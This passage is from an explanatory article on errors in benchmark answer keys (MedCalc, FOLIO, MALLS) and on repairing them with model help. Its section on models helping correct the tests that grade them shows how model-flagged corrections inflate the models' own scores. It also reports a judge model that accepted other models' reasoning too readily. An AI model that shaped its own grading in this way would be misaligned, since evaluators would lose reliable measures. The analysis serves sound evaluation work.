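The doctors agreed with Gemini's new keys on 37 of the 50 items (74%) and with the original keys on 10 (20%). These were the most disputed items, so the original keys were correct on much more than 20% of the whole test. Some errors were mechanical here too. In one, the program counted the same value twice when it calculated a coma score.

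Four leading models scored 63% to 69% on the 887 items with the original keys, and 16 to 23 points higher with the new ones. But if Gemini's keys were wrong on 13 of the 50 items that doctors saw, some of the keys that no doctor saw are probably wrong too.

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers trained in logic read every item in parts of two tests that ask models to translate English into formal logic. They found wrong formulas in the answer keys for 42.5% of 275 FOLIO items and 42% of 100 MALLS items. The makers of MALLS had described its test items as human-checked. An item counted as wrong if it had a single wrong formula, and some FOLIO items contain a story of about six sentences.

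Correcting the answer keys raised three models' scores by 11 to 23 points. It also widened Google's Gemma 4's lead over GPT-4o-mini on the FOLIO items from 2.5 points to 12.7.

Brunello and colleagues then used their corrections to simulate a repair method that needs less human review. A language model labels each formula right, wrong or uncertain, and proposes a replacement for any it doesn't label right. People review the uncertain items first, then those labelled wrong and finally those labelled right. With Gemma as the judge, 90% of the formulas were correct after people had reviewed about 20% of FOLIO or 5% of MALLS. Reviewing the original items in random order would have required checking 76% to reach the same level.

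But most of the improvement in MALLS must have come from the model. Reviewing 5 of 100 items can correct at most 5 of the 42 wrong formulas, which would raise accuracy from 58% to 63%. The rest of the rise to 90% came from replacements that the simulation accepted without human review.

That works well on a test as faulty as MALLS. But when Brunello and colleagues applied the method to a third set, whose formulas were all correct, the models' unreviewed changes made up to 5% of them incorrect. On a generated test with 4% wrong keys, unreviewed changes like these could add more errors than they remove. The researchers advise trying the method on a small checked sample first.

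### When models help correct the tests that grade them

Models usually flag a key because their own answers differ from it. They don't flag a wrong key that matches their answers, so correcting the flagged keys tends to raise their scores.

Suppose 400 of a test's 10,000 answer keys are wrong. A model with a true accuracy of 90% answers 300 of those items correctly and gives the same wrong answer as the key on the other 100. Its measured score is 88%. If people then correct only the 300 wrong keys that differ from the model's answers, its score rises to 91%, which is 1 point too high, even though the test now has 100 wrong keys instead of 400.

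Asking several models doesn't solve this if they make the same mistakes. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their five reviews all came from one model, so the vote wouldn't correct a consistent misreading of a scoring rule. Land and Bikel removed the model that judged their flagged items from the panel of 114, and the ranking of suspicious items hardly changed, but this check can't rule out errors that all the models share. When they read the top flagged items themselves, they found that the judge sometimes accepted another model's reasoning too readily.

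The people who check the items can be influenced as well. In the first step of the MedCalc audit, a doctor read Gemini's criticisms of seven keys and agreed with all seven. This agreement is much weaker evidence than the results of the third step, where the doctors worked out their answers without seeing Gemini's.

Klie and colleagues warn that checking only suspicious items gives a biased estimate of the overall error rate. A better plan is to check the suspicious items and also a random sample of the rest. In the example of 10,000 items, suppose software flags 400, of which 300 have wrong keys. People check all 400, then another 500 at random from the remaining 9,600, and find five more wrong keys. They can then correct 305 keys and estimate that between about 0.4% and 2.3% of the unflagged items had wrong keys. A purely random sample of 900 would have found only about 36 wrong keys.
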